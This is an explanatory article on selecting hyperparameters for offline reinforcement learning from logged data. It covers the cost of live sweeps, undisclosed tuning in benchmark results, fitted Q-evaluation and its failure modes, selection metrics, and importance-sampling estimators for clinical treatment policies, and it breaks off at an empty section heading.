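# Choosing hyperparameters for offline reinforcement learning without trials in the deployment environment

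## Why hyperparameters cannot be tuned by live trials

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that together earn as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns online, by trying actions in its environment, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to work out a better way of deciding using only a fixed log of decisions made by people or other programs, along with what followed. This approach suits hospitals, vehicle fleets and industrial plants, where records are plentiful and experiments are dangerous or expensive.

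Every offline method has hyperparameters that must be set before training, and the results depend heavily on them. Most researchers choose them by training a policy under each of many settings, running all the policies in the environment and keeping the one that scores best. Outside a simulator, this requires the live experiments that offline learning is meant to avoid.

### Learning from a log

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, use the treatment of a patient as one of their examples. At each step the decision-maker faces a *state*, here the patient's symptoms and test results. It takes an *action*, such as giving a drug or ordering another test, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. A designer might set the reward at 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns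 an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a policy's *value* is its expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The average runs over episodes in which π itself makes the decisions. That condition causes most of the difficulty later on.

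Many algorithms use a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q(s, a) can be defined recursively as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the next state and the action the policy takes there. These algorithms learn an estimate of Q, called the *critic*, and shift the policy towards actions with high estimated Q-values.

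The log consists of transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions, in this case the physicians. *Coverage* is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that a new policy would visit. If physicians never gave a high dose to patients with failing kidneys, the log contains no evidence of its effect on them, and a policy that recommends one for such patients is choosing an action that the log does not cover well.

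To improve on the logged behavior, a policy must act differently somewhere, so offline learning has to answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual or "what if" questions, and errors in the answers can compound. Their tutorial gives a bound for an unusually easy case, in which every logged state is labeled with the best action. Suppose a policy trained on those labels errs with probability ε in states like the logged ones. Over an episode of H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one mistake may carry it into states that the log does not contain, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can visit states under its own policy and get labels for them, the bound grows only as Hε. With ε at 0.01 and H at 100, and ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake in the whole episode.

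### Hyperparameters and the missing test set

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines hyperparameters as configuration variables that control how a learning algorithm behaves. The algorithm does not adjust them itself. Common examples are the learning rate (the size of each correction during training), the number and width of a neural network's layers, and the number of training steps.

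Offline reinforcement learning adds another, the strength of *conservatism*. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, write a whole family of methods as the search for the policy that maximises

J_D(π) − α · D(π, π_β)

Here J_D(π) is the return that the policy would earn if the logged transitions were the whole environment, D measures how far the policy differs from the behaviour policy π_β, and α is the hyperparameter. A large α produces a policy that nearly copies the physicians' decisions, while a small α allows the policy to favour actions that have high estimated values but barely appear in the log, so those estimates may be wrong.

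The choice of hyperparameters can decide which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe a study of sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, reached 91.56% accuracy after a careful hyperparameter search, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional networks, the leading method at the time.

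The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard way to choose hyperparameters in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict a known answer. Practitioners hold back part of the data as a validation set, train a model under each hyperparameter setting, and keep the setting whose model has the lowest error on the validation set. This works because every held-back example includes the correct answer, so a photograph labeled "cat" can be used to grade any classifier, whatever it predicts.

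Held-out data from a treatment log cannot be used to evaluate a policy the way a validation set is used to evaluate a supervised model. The log contains what the physicians did and what happened next. If a candidate policy would have chosen another drug on the third day, the rest of the record describes a course of treatment that the policy would not have followed. Kumar and colleagues note that validation loss is a proxy for test loss in supervised learning, but a policy's return has no direct proxy that can be computed offline. They define overfitting for conservative methods as a very low training loss together with a low true return, and point out that nobody can check the true return without running the policy.

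Held-back transitions can still be used to measure how often a candidate agrees with the physicians, but an exact copy of the behaviour policy would score perfectly, so this measure penalises any improvement. They can also be used to measure how well the critic predicts what followed the logged actions, but this does not show how well it predicts the results of actions the candidate would take instead. The nearest substitute for a validation score is off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's value from data that another policy produced and is itself a hard problem.

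The most important hyperparameter, how close the learned policy stays to the original one, is also the hardest to tune from logged data. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that it "cannot realistically be tuned" using value estimates made from the log. Setting it requires knowing how far a policy can depart from the log before the estimate of its value becomes unreliable, and the estimate does not provide that information.

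### What a live sweep costs

A *sweep* trains a policy under each of many hyperparameter settings and compares the results. Even a modest sweep grows quickly. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) crossed two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and eight training lengths on simulated control tasks, which makes 64 combinations. They used three algorithms, one of them at two values of an additional parameter, which brought the total to 256 policies per task. To learn each policy's true value, they ran it for 100 episodes, or 25,600 episodes in total for a single task.

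In simulation, the check takes only computing time. Some of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, with episodes of 400 steps at 20 steps a second, or 20 seconds each. On a physical arm, the check's 25,600 episodes would take about 142 hours, or nearly six days of continuous motion, not counting time to put the blocks back. If each episode were one patient's course of treatment, the check would need 25,600 patients, and 25,500 of them would receive care under a policy that the sweep later rejected.

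More recent sweeps are larger. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets and evaluated each policy for 100 episodes, about 16.3 million simulated episodes in all. They ran roughly 200 trials per algorithm on each dataset in the full search. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but at 100 episodes each, even those trials require 2,500 to 5,000 episodes to tune one algorithm for one task.

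Live trials can also be unsafe, because nobody knows in advance which settings produce good policies, so a sweep has to run bad ones too. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that a partly trained one "would be out of the question". In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) extend the point to any setting where failure endangers life, saying that the operator needs a reliable estimate of performance before the first live decision. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) raises the same concern in a lower-stakes setting, policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, and calls for selecting policies using only historical data before any reaches real service.

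Live trials are also noisy. Suppose two policies for a pass-or-fail task succeed 60% and 50% of the time. After 100 episodes each, the standard error of the difference between their observed success rates is 7 percentage points, and the worse policy will come out ahead about 7% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. The problem is worse with 256 candidates, because the highest observed average is probably due in part to luck. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) also found that some policies have a lower average return than their rivals but a higher return in their best episode. Such a "distractor policy" can look best after a few episodes.

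Even where live trials are safe and precise, they require the interaction with the environment that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Fellows and colleagues describe the usual cycle as offline training, online evaluation, adjustment of the hyperparameters and retraining, so each pass requires more live interaction. Paine and colleagues write that evaluation in the environment "undermines the main aim of offline RL". An operator who can run 25,600 live episodes to tune hyperparameters could instead use them as training data, and might then have little need for a purely offline method.

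Live trials of a handful of candidates are still reasonable where episodes are short and failures are minor and reversible. For example, a warehouse robot that drops a soft parcel does little harm, and a supervisor can stop it. Levine and colleagues also consider active learning quite feasible for robotic manipulation. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) argue in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* that the acceptable number of trials depends on the problem and on the operator's hardware, time and capacity for testing.

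A simulator removes the danger of live trials if it ranks policies as the real environment would. Engineers need evidence of this from the states that the candidate policies visit, which may differ from the states in which they checked the simulator. A simulator good enough for selecting policies is often good enough for training them, as suggested by the common practice in robotics and driving of training a policy in simulation and then transferring it. The hard cases are those with logged data but no trusted simulator.

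### Four degrees of live contact

Some of the confusion in the field arises because authors use "offline" for quite different amounts of live interaction. Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings in relation to *deployment*, the moment from which a policy's live performance counts.

| Setting | Trained offline | Live interaction before deployment | Change after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
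| 1. Zero-shot | One policy | None | None |
| 2a. Selection before deployment | A set of policies | A limited number of evaluations, to pick one | None |
| 2b. Selection after deployment | A set of policies | None | Switching among the set according to live results |
| 3. Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited | Fine-tuning on live data |

In zero-shot deployment, which is how offline learning is usually described, all choices, including hyperparameters, must be based on the log or prior knowledge. Selection before deployment allows a trial period whose failures still affect people but don't count towards the final score. Selection after deployment has no such period, so each poor policy lowers actual performance until the operator identifies the problem. Both forms of selection keep the policies fixed, while offline-to-online learning continues to train the policy on data collected during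 deployment.

In practice, some pipelines combine offline training with live trials. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline that trains several candidates offline, estimates their values from logged data or live trials, and fine-tunes only the apparent best. According to the paper, when the *online budget* (the number of live episodes available) is fixed, episodes used to find out which policy is best can't be used to improve one.

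Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same across datasets. Without this rule, an author can choose different ranges for each task and effectively propose a different method each time under the same name.

### Tuning hidden in published scores

Benchmark studies can legitimately run an already chosen policy in a simulator to report its score. The problem arises when researchers also use such scores to choose which policy to report. Jackson and colleagues found that many researchers present their results as offline learning but report final performance after extensive tuning in the target environment. This is selection before deployment, with no stated limit on the number of trials. The amount of tuning varies with the number of hyperparameters and the computing resources available, so two published scores may differ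 because one team searched more. Researchers also tend to assume they have a precise estimate of every policy's value, and they rarely mention how many episodes that would take.

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) traces the tuning of Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an influential offline algorithm that pushes down the critic's estimates for actions outside the log. CQL builds on online algorithms that earlier researchers had already tuned for the same environments, so its inherited settings carried some knowledge of those environments. Its developers then chose the step size by the live performance of the trained policy. The inherited tuning is easy to overlook, because a paper can use tuned values without running a sweep of its own.

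*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) listed hyperparameter tuning among the field's biggest open problems and noted that most methods trained for a fixed number of steps and then evaluated the final policy online. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which introduced a method that learns a model of the environment, called online evaluation the most common way to choose settings for such methods. The paper was unusual in reporting results both for settings chosen online and for settings chosen by an offline rule that favoured low and stable Q-values. The version tuned offline performed respectably, but not as well as the one tuned online.

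Trials that a results table leaves out can account for an algorithm's entire lead. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov reanalysed published results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. CQL's best policy scored 2,832, which is 30% higher than the 2,179 scored by behavioural cloning, a method that simply copies the logged actions. But the CQL figure was the best of 30 settings and the cloning figure the best of three. If an operator deployed one policy picked at random, the expected scores were 1,773 for CQL and 1,794 for cloning, and cloning stayed ahead for operators who could try up to four policies. An operator who can test 30 policies on the robot can expect the 30% lead, but one who can test only a single policy can't rely on it without a good way of choosing offline.

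Tuning also changes how more elaborate algorithms compare. Omi and colleagues compared their own tuned versions with reference versions that used published or closest available settings. With tuning, implicit Q-learning overtook batch-constrained Q-learning on the 49 shared datasets. They also found that hyperparameters usually affect results more than random seeds do, so extra seeds cannot make up for an uneven search.

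The practice continues, though more papers now disclose it. For its offline experiments, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) swept two hyperparameters in each environment, kept the best-performing combination and reran it with 20 new seeds. The new seeds guard against a lucky training run, but the combination was still chosen for its performance in the environment where the paper reports its score. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls tuning for each dataset overly optimistic wherever online evaluation is unavailable. It used one configuration for each family of tasks, took key values from earlier algorithms and did not select hyperparameters using its own returns. This is stricter, but the earlier values may themselves have been tuned online, as were those that CQL carried over.

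### How to score a selection method

Paine and colleagues compared value estimates made from the log with the candidate policies' true values in several ways. Later studies rely mainly on two of these comparisons.

*Rank correlation* measures how well the estimated order of the policies matches the true order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For n policies without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's estimated rank and its true rank. Kendall's version, also common, counts the pairs of policies that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs.

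*Regret at k* is the highest true value in the whole set of policies minus the highest true value among the k policies with the highest estimates. Regret at 1 suits zero-shot deployment, where the operator deploys the policy with the highest estimate without trying it live first. Regret at 5 suits an operator who can run five policies live for long enough to tell which is best.

The two measures can disagree sharply. In this invented example, two estimators score the same five policies.

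| Policy | True value | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| E | 45 | 40 | 60 |

Estimator X ranks the policies correctly except that it swaps A and B. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. But X selects B, whose true value is 60, so its regret at 1 is 30 points, a third of the best policy's value. Estimator Y ranks A first and the other four in reverse order. Its squared differences sum to 20 and its coefficient is 0, but it selects the best policy, so its regret is 0. An operator who must deploy one policy without a live trial would do better with Y, while one who can try an estimator's top two policies live would find A with either, since X ranks it second.

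Y may have succeeded by luck, and an estimator that cannot reliably rank policies will not keep finding the best one across many sets of candidates. Rank correlation gives some warning of this because it uses every policy in the set, while regret on a single set depends on very few of them. Absolute accuracy matters less for selection than rank correlation or regret. An estimator that overstated every policy's value by exactly 1,000 would still have a rank correlation of 1 and no regret.

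Both measures require the true value of every candidate policy, so a study can report them only where it can run all the candidates, including the bad ones. This is why most of the evidence on offline selection comes from simulators.

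## Ranking 2,560 simulated-control policies from logged data

Paine and colleagues established the modern approach to offline hyperparameter selection. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they ranked 256 policies from a hyperparameter sweep using only the logged data, then checked the rankings against the policies' actual performance in simulation. They concluded that "offline hyperparameter selection is within reach", even for tasks with camera images and long episodes. Later researchers have reused their workflow, and have both adopted and criticised the estimator they favoured, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

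### Train, score, shortlist

The workflow has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the log under each of many hyperparameter settings.
2. Compute a score for each policy from the log, without running the policy.
3. Run the k policies with the highest scores in the real environment.

This workflow is zero-shot deployment when k = 1 and selection before deployment when k is larger. It therefore reduces interaction with the deployment environment but does not always eliminate it.

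Paine and colleagues distinguish selection from off-policy evaluation in general. In selection, the operator knows how the candidates relate to the log, since they all learned from it. They also distinguish selection from tuning, which includes a strategy for deciding which settings to try. Selection can at most find the best candidate, which will still be bad if the sweep produced only bad policies.

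### How fitted Q-evaluation works

FQE takes one fixed policy π and learns a Q-function for it from logged transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state. It works in rounds. In round k + 1, it computes a target for every transition from the previous round's Q-function:

y = r + γ Qₖ(s′, π(s′))

It then fits a new function to those targets by ordinary regression:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function f with the smallest average (f(s, a) − y)²

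The reward and the next state come from the log, but π chooses the next action, so FQE can evaluate a policy that did not produce the data. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its target is just r. After the last round, FQE estimates the policy's value as the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the initial states s₀ in the log.

A small invented problem shows the arithmetic. Each episode has two steps. The agent chooses left or right at each step, and both first moves lead to the same second state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The log contains two episodes. In the first, the agent went left twice and earned rewards of 1 and then 2. In the second, it went right twice and earned 0 and then 10. The candidate policy goes left and then right, a combination that isn't in the log. All Q-values start at 0.

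| Step and action | Logged reward | Q after round 1 | Q after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, left | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| First step, right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Second step, left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second step, right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After round 1, the Q-values contain only immediate rewards. In round 2, both first-step targets use the value of going right at the second step, because that is what the candidate would do. A third round would not change the Q-values. The candidate starts by going left, so its estimated value is 10, which is correct and higher than the discounted return of either logged episode (2.8 and 9).

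The example also shows how FQE can fail. Suppose neither logged episode had gone right at the second step. Then no target would correct the Q-value of going right there, and a neural network would extrapolate it from other data. If the network output 20, the candidate's estimated value would be 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and more rounds would not lower it.

Paine and colleagues replaced the exact regression with 250,000 small corrections to a neural network. In their simplified code, the targets come from a second copy of the network, which is refreshed every 100 corrections and serves as Qₖ until the next refresh. Their critics also predicted a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number, but on the four simplest tasks an ordinary critic gave estimates in a similar range.

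They chose FQE because it is simple and scales to large problems. One alternative, importance sampling, reweights logged returns by how likely the candidate policy is to take the logged actions, which is difficult when actions are continuous. Another, learning a model of the environment, is difficult when the states are camera images.

### Ten tasks and three algorithms

The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to steering a simulated human body with 56 degrees of freedom.

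| Group | Tasks | Episodes in each log | What the policy observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control suite | Cartpole swing-up, cheetah run, finger turn, walker walk | 100; 2,000; 2,000; 800 | Physical state, such as joint positions and velocities |
| Robot arm | Box, stack banana, insertion, slide | 8,000 each | Joint readings and two small camera images |
| Humanoid | Corridor, gaps | 16,000 each | Images from a camera that the policy controls |

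The logs came from agents that were learning online. For the control suite, the researchers trained an agent three times and saved episodes from throughout each run. They did the same for the robot arm, with 100 human demonstrations per task to help the agent explore. The humanoid logs also mixed successful and failed episodes from entire training runs. All the logs therefore had unusually broad coverage, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones.

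The three algorithms differ in how closely the policy follows the logged actions. Behavioural cloning copies them. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) also copies them, but gives more weight to those its critic rates highly. D4PG (distributed distributional deep deterministic policy gradient) has no conservatism. It does not use the logged actions when it updates the policy, and instead moves the policy towards the action its critic rates highest.

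All three algorithms used the same rule to train their critics. Cloning does not need a critic, but the researchers trained one alongside it for comparison. Using the same rule isolates the effect of the policy update, so the rule cannot explain any difference in how hard the algorithms' policies are to evaluate.

The sweep produced 64 cloning policies, 128 CRR policies and 64 D4PG policies per task. Paine and colleagues then ran FQE once for each policy, which took 64 million updates per task, or 250,000 per policy. Evaluating a policy therefore took more updates than training it, since no candidate had trained for more than 225,000 steps.

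### Why the training critic misleads

The score that takes the least computation uses the critics already available when training ends. An operator could average each training critic's values over the initial states and pick the policy with the highest average. Paine and colleagues found that this score overestimated policies' values on all ten tasks, most for D4PG, less for CRR and least for cloning. Among the tasks, the overestimation was largest for the humanoid, where in extreme cases the training critics made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst.

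The likely cause is that D4PG trains its policy to choose the actions its critic rates highest. For actions missing from the log, the critic's estimates are too high in some places and too low in others. The policy therefore tends to settle on actions whose estimates are too high, and there is no new data to correct them. An operator who then picks the candidate with the highest estimate favours overestimates again, this time across the whole sweep. If a cloned policy with a true value of 50 has an estimate of 55, and a D4PG policy with a true value of 5 has an estimate of 90, the operator will deploy the D4PG policy.

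Fitting a new critic with FQE substantially reduced the overestimation for every algorithm and every task group, probably in part because the policy stays fixed during FQE and is not optimized against the new critic's errors. But the new critic learns from the same log and may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. FQE still greatly overestimated D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks.

The plots also suggested that better policies were overestimated less. This is a problem for selection, because larger overestimates move worse policies up the ranking.

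Some researchers still defend FQE for ranking despite its bias. *DT²* (2026), which presents a method for building simulators to help choose between policies, uses FQE to estimate the difference in value between each pair and argues that systematic errors will tend to cancel in such comparisons. They do cancel if FQE overestimates both policies by the same amount, which is plausible for two similar policies from one algorithm. Paine and colleagues' results give less reason to expect this across algorithms, since the size of the error depended on which algorithm produced the policy.

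### Which score ranked the policies best

Paine and colleagues tried four ways of turning a critic into a score and applied each to the training critics and to the critics refitted with FQE.

| Score | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value at initial states | Average Q-value of the policy's own action in the log's initial states | Best with FQE, second best with the training critic |
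| Average value | The same average over all logged states | Similar, but slightly worse |
| Soft off-policy classification | Average Q-value of logged actions in successful episodes, minus the average for all logged actions | Worse than the value at initial states with either critic |
| Temporal-difference error | Average of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a) over the log | Quite poor |

Ranking policies by FQE's value at initial states gave a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks for cloning and for CRR. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was quite low for D4PG. It was also low on those tasks when the researchers ranked all three algorithms together, because the misjudged D4PG policies disrupted the combined order. Ranking with the training critics produced the same pattern, with lower correlations throughout.

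Soft off-policy classification assumes that a good critic gives higher values to actions that led to success. The original, stricter version suits only tasks with a goal and a success-or-failure reward, according to *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The soft version counts an episode as successful if its return is above a threshold. Paine and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the best, which an operator without live returns could not do, but the score still ranked policies less well. They suggest that the critic's values may be poor along failed episodes, where a learned policy may behave very differently from the behaviour policy.

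*Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a workshop version of the study, compares its best combination (CRR, FQE and the value at initial states) with the closest earlier approach, soft classification using D4PG's training critic. The combination did significantly better.

The temporal-difference error measures how consistent a critic is with the logged transitions. Paine and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it reflects the quality of the critic more than that of the policy. A critic can accurately estimate the value of a poor policy. Their version also averages positive and negative errors, so errors of +10 on half the transitions and −10 on the rest would give a perfect score of 0.

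Squaring the errors prevents them from cancelling but adds a different problem, explained in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023). Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct Q-value is 0.5, yet every transition has a squared error of 0.25. In general, the average squared error equals the mean squared Bellman error, which is the quantity of interest, plus the variance of the targets. That variance can differ between critics, so the score can favour the wrong one.

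Paine and colleagues report regret at k = 5 as a share of the best policy's value. Regret was generally low for cloning and CRR, and often close to zero. For D4PG, it was often low and usually lower than the median policy's.

Beating the median policy is weak evidence, because the best of five randomly chosen policies would do so about 97% of the time. Regret close to zero is stronger evidence, but finding the best of the five selected policies takes 500 live episodes at the study's standard of 100 per policy. Judging zero-shot deployment would require results at k = 1.

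The design of the sweep may also have made ranking easier. The two learning rates differed by a factor of 100 and the two network widths by a factor of 16, and such coarse choices can produce large differences in performance. The 64 cloning policies came from only eight combinations of width, depth and learning rate, each at eight training lengths. Ranking these policies is probably easier than choosing among a few settings that an engineer has already selected as good.

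### How FQE got its own hyperparameters

FQE trains a neural network, so it needs its own network size, learning rate and training length. Fellows and colleagues object that the study required live tuning of these settings, which would mean the procedure as a whole was not offline.

The study's account supports only a weaker criticism. Paine and colleagues built FQE on existing code for CRR and kept its default hyperparameters for all ten tasks: a width of 1,024, four network blocks, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 250,000 steps. They ran FQE 256 times per task, once for each of 256 policies, so they could not have swept FQE's settings.

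Live results may still have influenced the defaults. CRR's developers had already used the same robot-arm logs in their own experiments. If they chose the defaults by running policies in those environments, as was common practice, FQE inherited some of that tuning. Paine and colleagues do not report how the defaults were chosen.

A more serious problem is that an operator with a new task cannot tell whether the defaults suit it. Paine and colleagues could see that their settings worked because they knew the true value of every policy. Fellows and colleagues point out that the procedure gives no principled way to tell when an estimate is reliable, and the original study did not examine how much data is enough. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation" because tuning the learning algorithm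 requires first tuning the evaluator. Several groups have since looked for solutions.

Paine and colleagues varied only one FQE setting, the number of training steps, and only on the control suite. The ranking was fairly stable and generally did not get worse with longer training, although for D4PG on the cartpole task it eventually broke down. However, *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) tracked FQE's error during training on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, and found that FQE diverged in several cases, including datasets for Hopper and a simulated two-legged walker. On such data, an operator would have to decide when to stop training without being able to measure the error.

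### Narrower logs

The logs in the original study favoured FQE. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, including Paine and Paduraru, explain why in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), where they describe a similar set of tasks. Data from the whole of an online agent's training cover many states and actions, including bad ones, and candidates trained on the same log tend to visit states that the log contains. Their benchmark also includes a harder set of tasks, with narrower logs and candidates trained separately online. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that FQE was the most effective method in this benchmark, so FQE also did well outside the first study.

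Few operators have logs like those from an agent's full training. Factory operators, like physicians, tend to repeat choices they know are safe.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *NeoRL*, built logs closer to these conditions and tested FQE on nine of them, all for a simulated two-legged walker. The behaviour policies earned about 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's return, with some random noise in their actions, and the logs contained 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes. The candidates came from several offline algorithms, and FQE ran with published hyperparameters. The researchers scored each candidate from 0 for the worst policy in the set to 1 for the best.

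The rank correlation averaged −0.005, no better than a random order, and was negative on five of the nine logs. FQE's top-ranked policy scored 0.091 on average, whereas a policy picked at random would have scored 0.430. A short live trial of FQE's top five policies would not have solved the problem, because even the best of them averaged 0.334.

With more data, FQE ranked the policies better overall but did not pick a better one. On the three logs with 9,999 episodes, the average correlation rose to about 0.25, while the top-ranked policy's average score fell to 0.015, almost the worst in the set. Severe overestimation of a few bad candidates would produce this pattern, with most policies in a somewhat sensible order but a failure at the top. Some candidates came from a method that learned a model of the environment and optimised against it with no penalty for leaving the data, and many of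 those policies performed very badly in live tests.

The experiment covers only one simulated body and omits CRR, the algorithm that Paine and colleagues recommended. It still shows that FQE with published settings can be much worse than random choice on narrow logs, even with thousands of episodes.

### Newer algorithms

Jackson and colleagues also object that the original study covers only behavioural cloning and two critic-based methods that later algorithms have outperformed. The exact correlations are therefore weak evidence about policies from a current algorithm. The broader finding, that policies close to the log are easier to evaluate, is more likely to carry over because it follows from what the log contains. Most current offline algorithms include some form of conservatism, which makes them more like CRR than D4PG in this respect.

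But the strength of that conservatism is usually one of the hyperparameters in the sweep, and FQE is most likely to overrate the policies trained with the weakest conservatism. One overrated policy can be selected even if FQE ranks all the others correctly. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving the weakest settings out of the sweep, but this also excludes any that would have performed well.

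Liu and colleagues found that FQE could not reliably rank policies on two Atari games, even though the policies were trained with CQL, a conservative algorithm.

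## Choosing a treatment policy from patient records

Testing candidate policies is hardest to justify when each episode is a patient's treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published since 2016. Three tested a policy in a prospective trial on people, and two tested one in a simulated environment. The other 45 relied entirely on historical records.

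Those records are often few, and often narrow like the walker logs on which FQE failed. Many clinical researchers therefore use estimators based on importance sampling instead. These average the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the candidate policy would have chosen.

### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Suppose patient i had return Gᵢ. The patient's weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the candidate policy π, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy π_b:

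wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Ordinary importance sampling averages the weighted returns of all n patients:

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

If the candidate policy would give a treatment twice as often as the clinicians did, patients who received it count double. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, the recorded state includes everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and the clinicians had some chance of choosing any treatment the candidate might choose.

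The weakness of importance sampling is its high variance. Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of ten steps, while the candidate policy always picks one particular treatment in each state. A record matches the candidate policy at all ten steps with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and every other record gets zero. Among 10,240 patients, about ten records should match. If 13 match and 11 of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 11 × 1,024 / 10,240, or 110%.

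Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂_WIS = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The same 13 records now give 11/13, or 85%. A WIS estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns and usually varies less, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the data grow. The estimate still depends on just 13 patients. If only one record had matched, the policy's estimated value would have been that patient's outcome.

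The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses this loss of data as a number of patients:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Thirteen matching records with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 13. Uneven weights make the ESS smaller than the number of matching records. For example, one record with a weight of 100 and a hundred records with a weight of 1 together have an ESS of about 4.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how severe the loss can be with real records. The study covered 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a nonzero weight under the learned policy.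 Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167.

The patients whose records matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. In one comparison using a weighted estimator, a policy of never treating anyone appeared best because the only records that matched it came from patients who had needed neither treatment. Weighting could correct for this only if some very sick patients had also gone untreated.

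A common remedy is to soften the candidate policy by giving its preferred treatment a probability of 1 − ε and spreading the small remainder ε over the others. More records then contribute to the estimate, but the estimate is for a slightly different policy.

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a learned Q-function, such as one from FQE. With a single decision per patient, it is

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

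where V̂(s) is the Q-function's average over the actions that the candidate would take in s. The first term is the Q-function's prediction, and the second uses recorded outcomes to correct it. Suppose the Q-function predicts 90% survival under the candidate. Half the patients received the candidate's treatment, so each has a weight of 2, and 70% of them survived. The average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.2, which brings the estimate down to 70%.

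For longer episodes without discounting, the weighted version averages this sum over patients:

Σₜ [w̃ₜ(rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + w̃ₜ₋₁V̂(sₜ)]

Here w̃ₜ is the patient's weight up to step t divided by the average weight at that step, and w̃₀ is 1. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the behaviour policy or the Q-function is correct. With limited data it can still vary widely. Its performance also depends on the effective sample size (*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, 2021).

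### Four estimators on simulated sepsis

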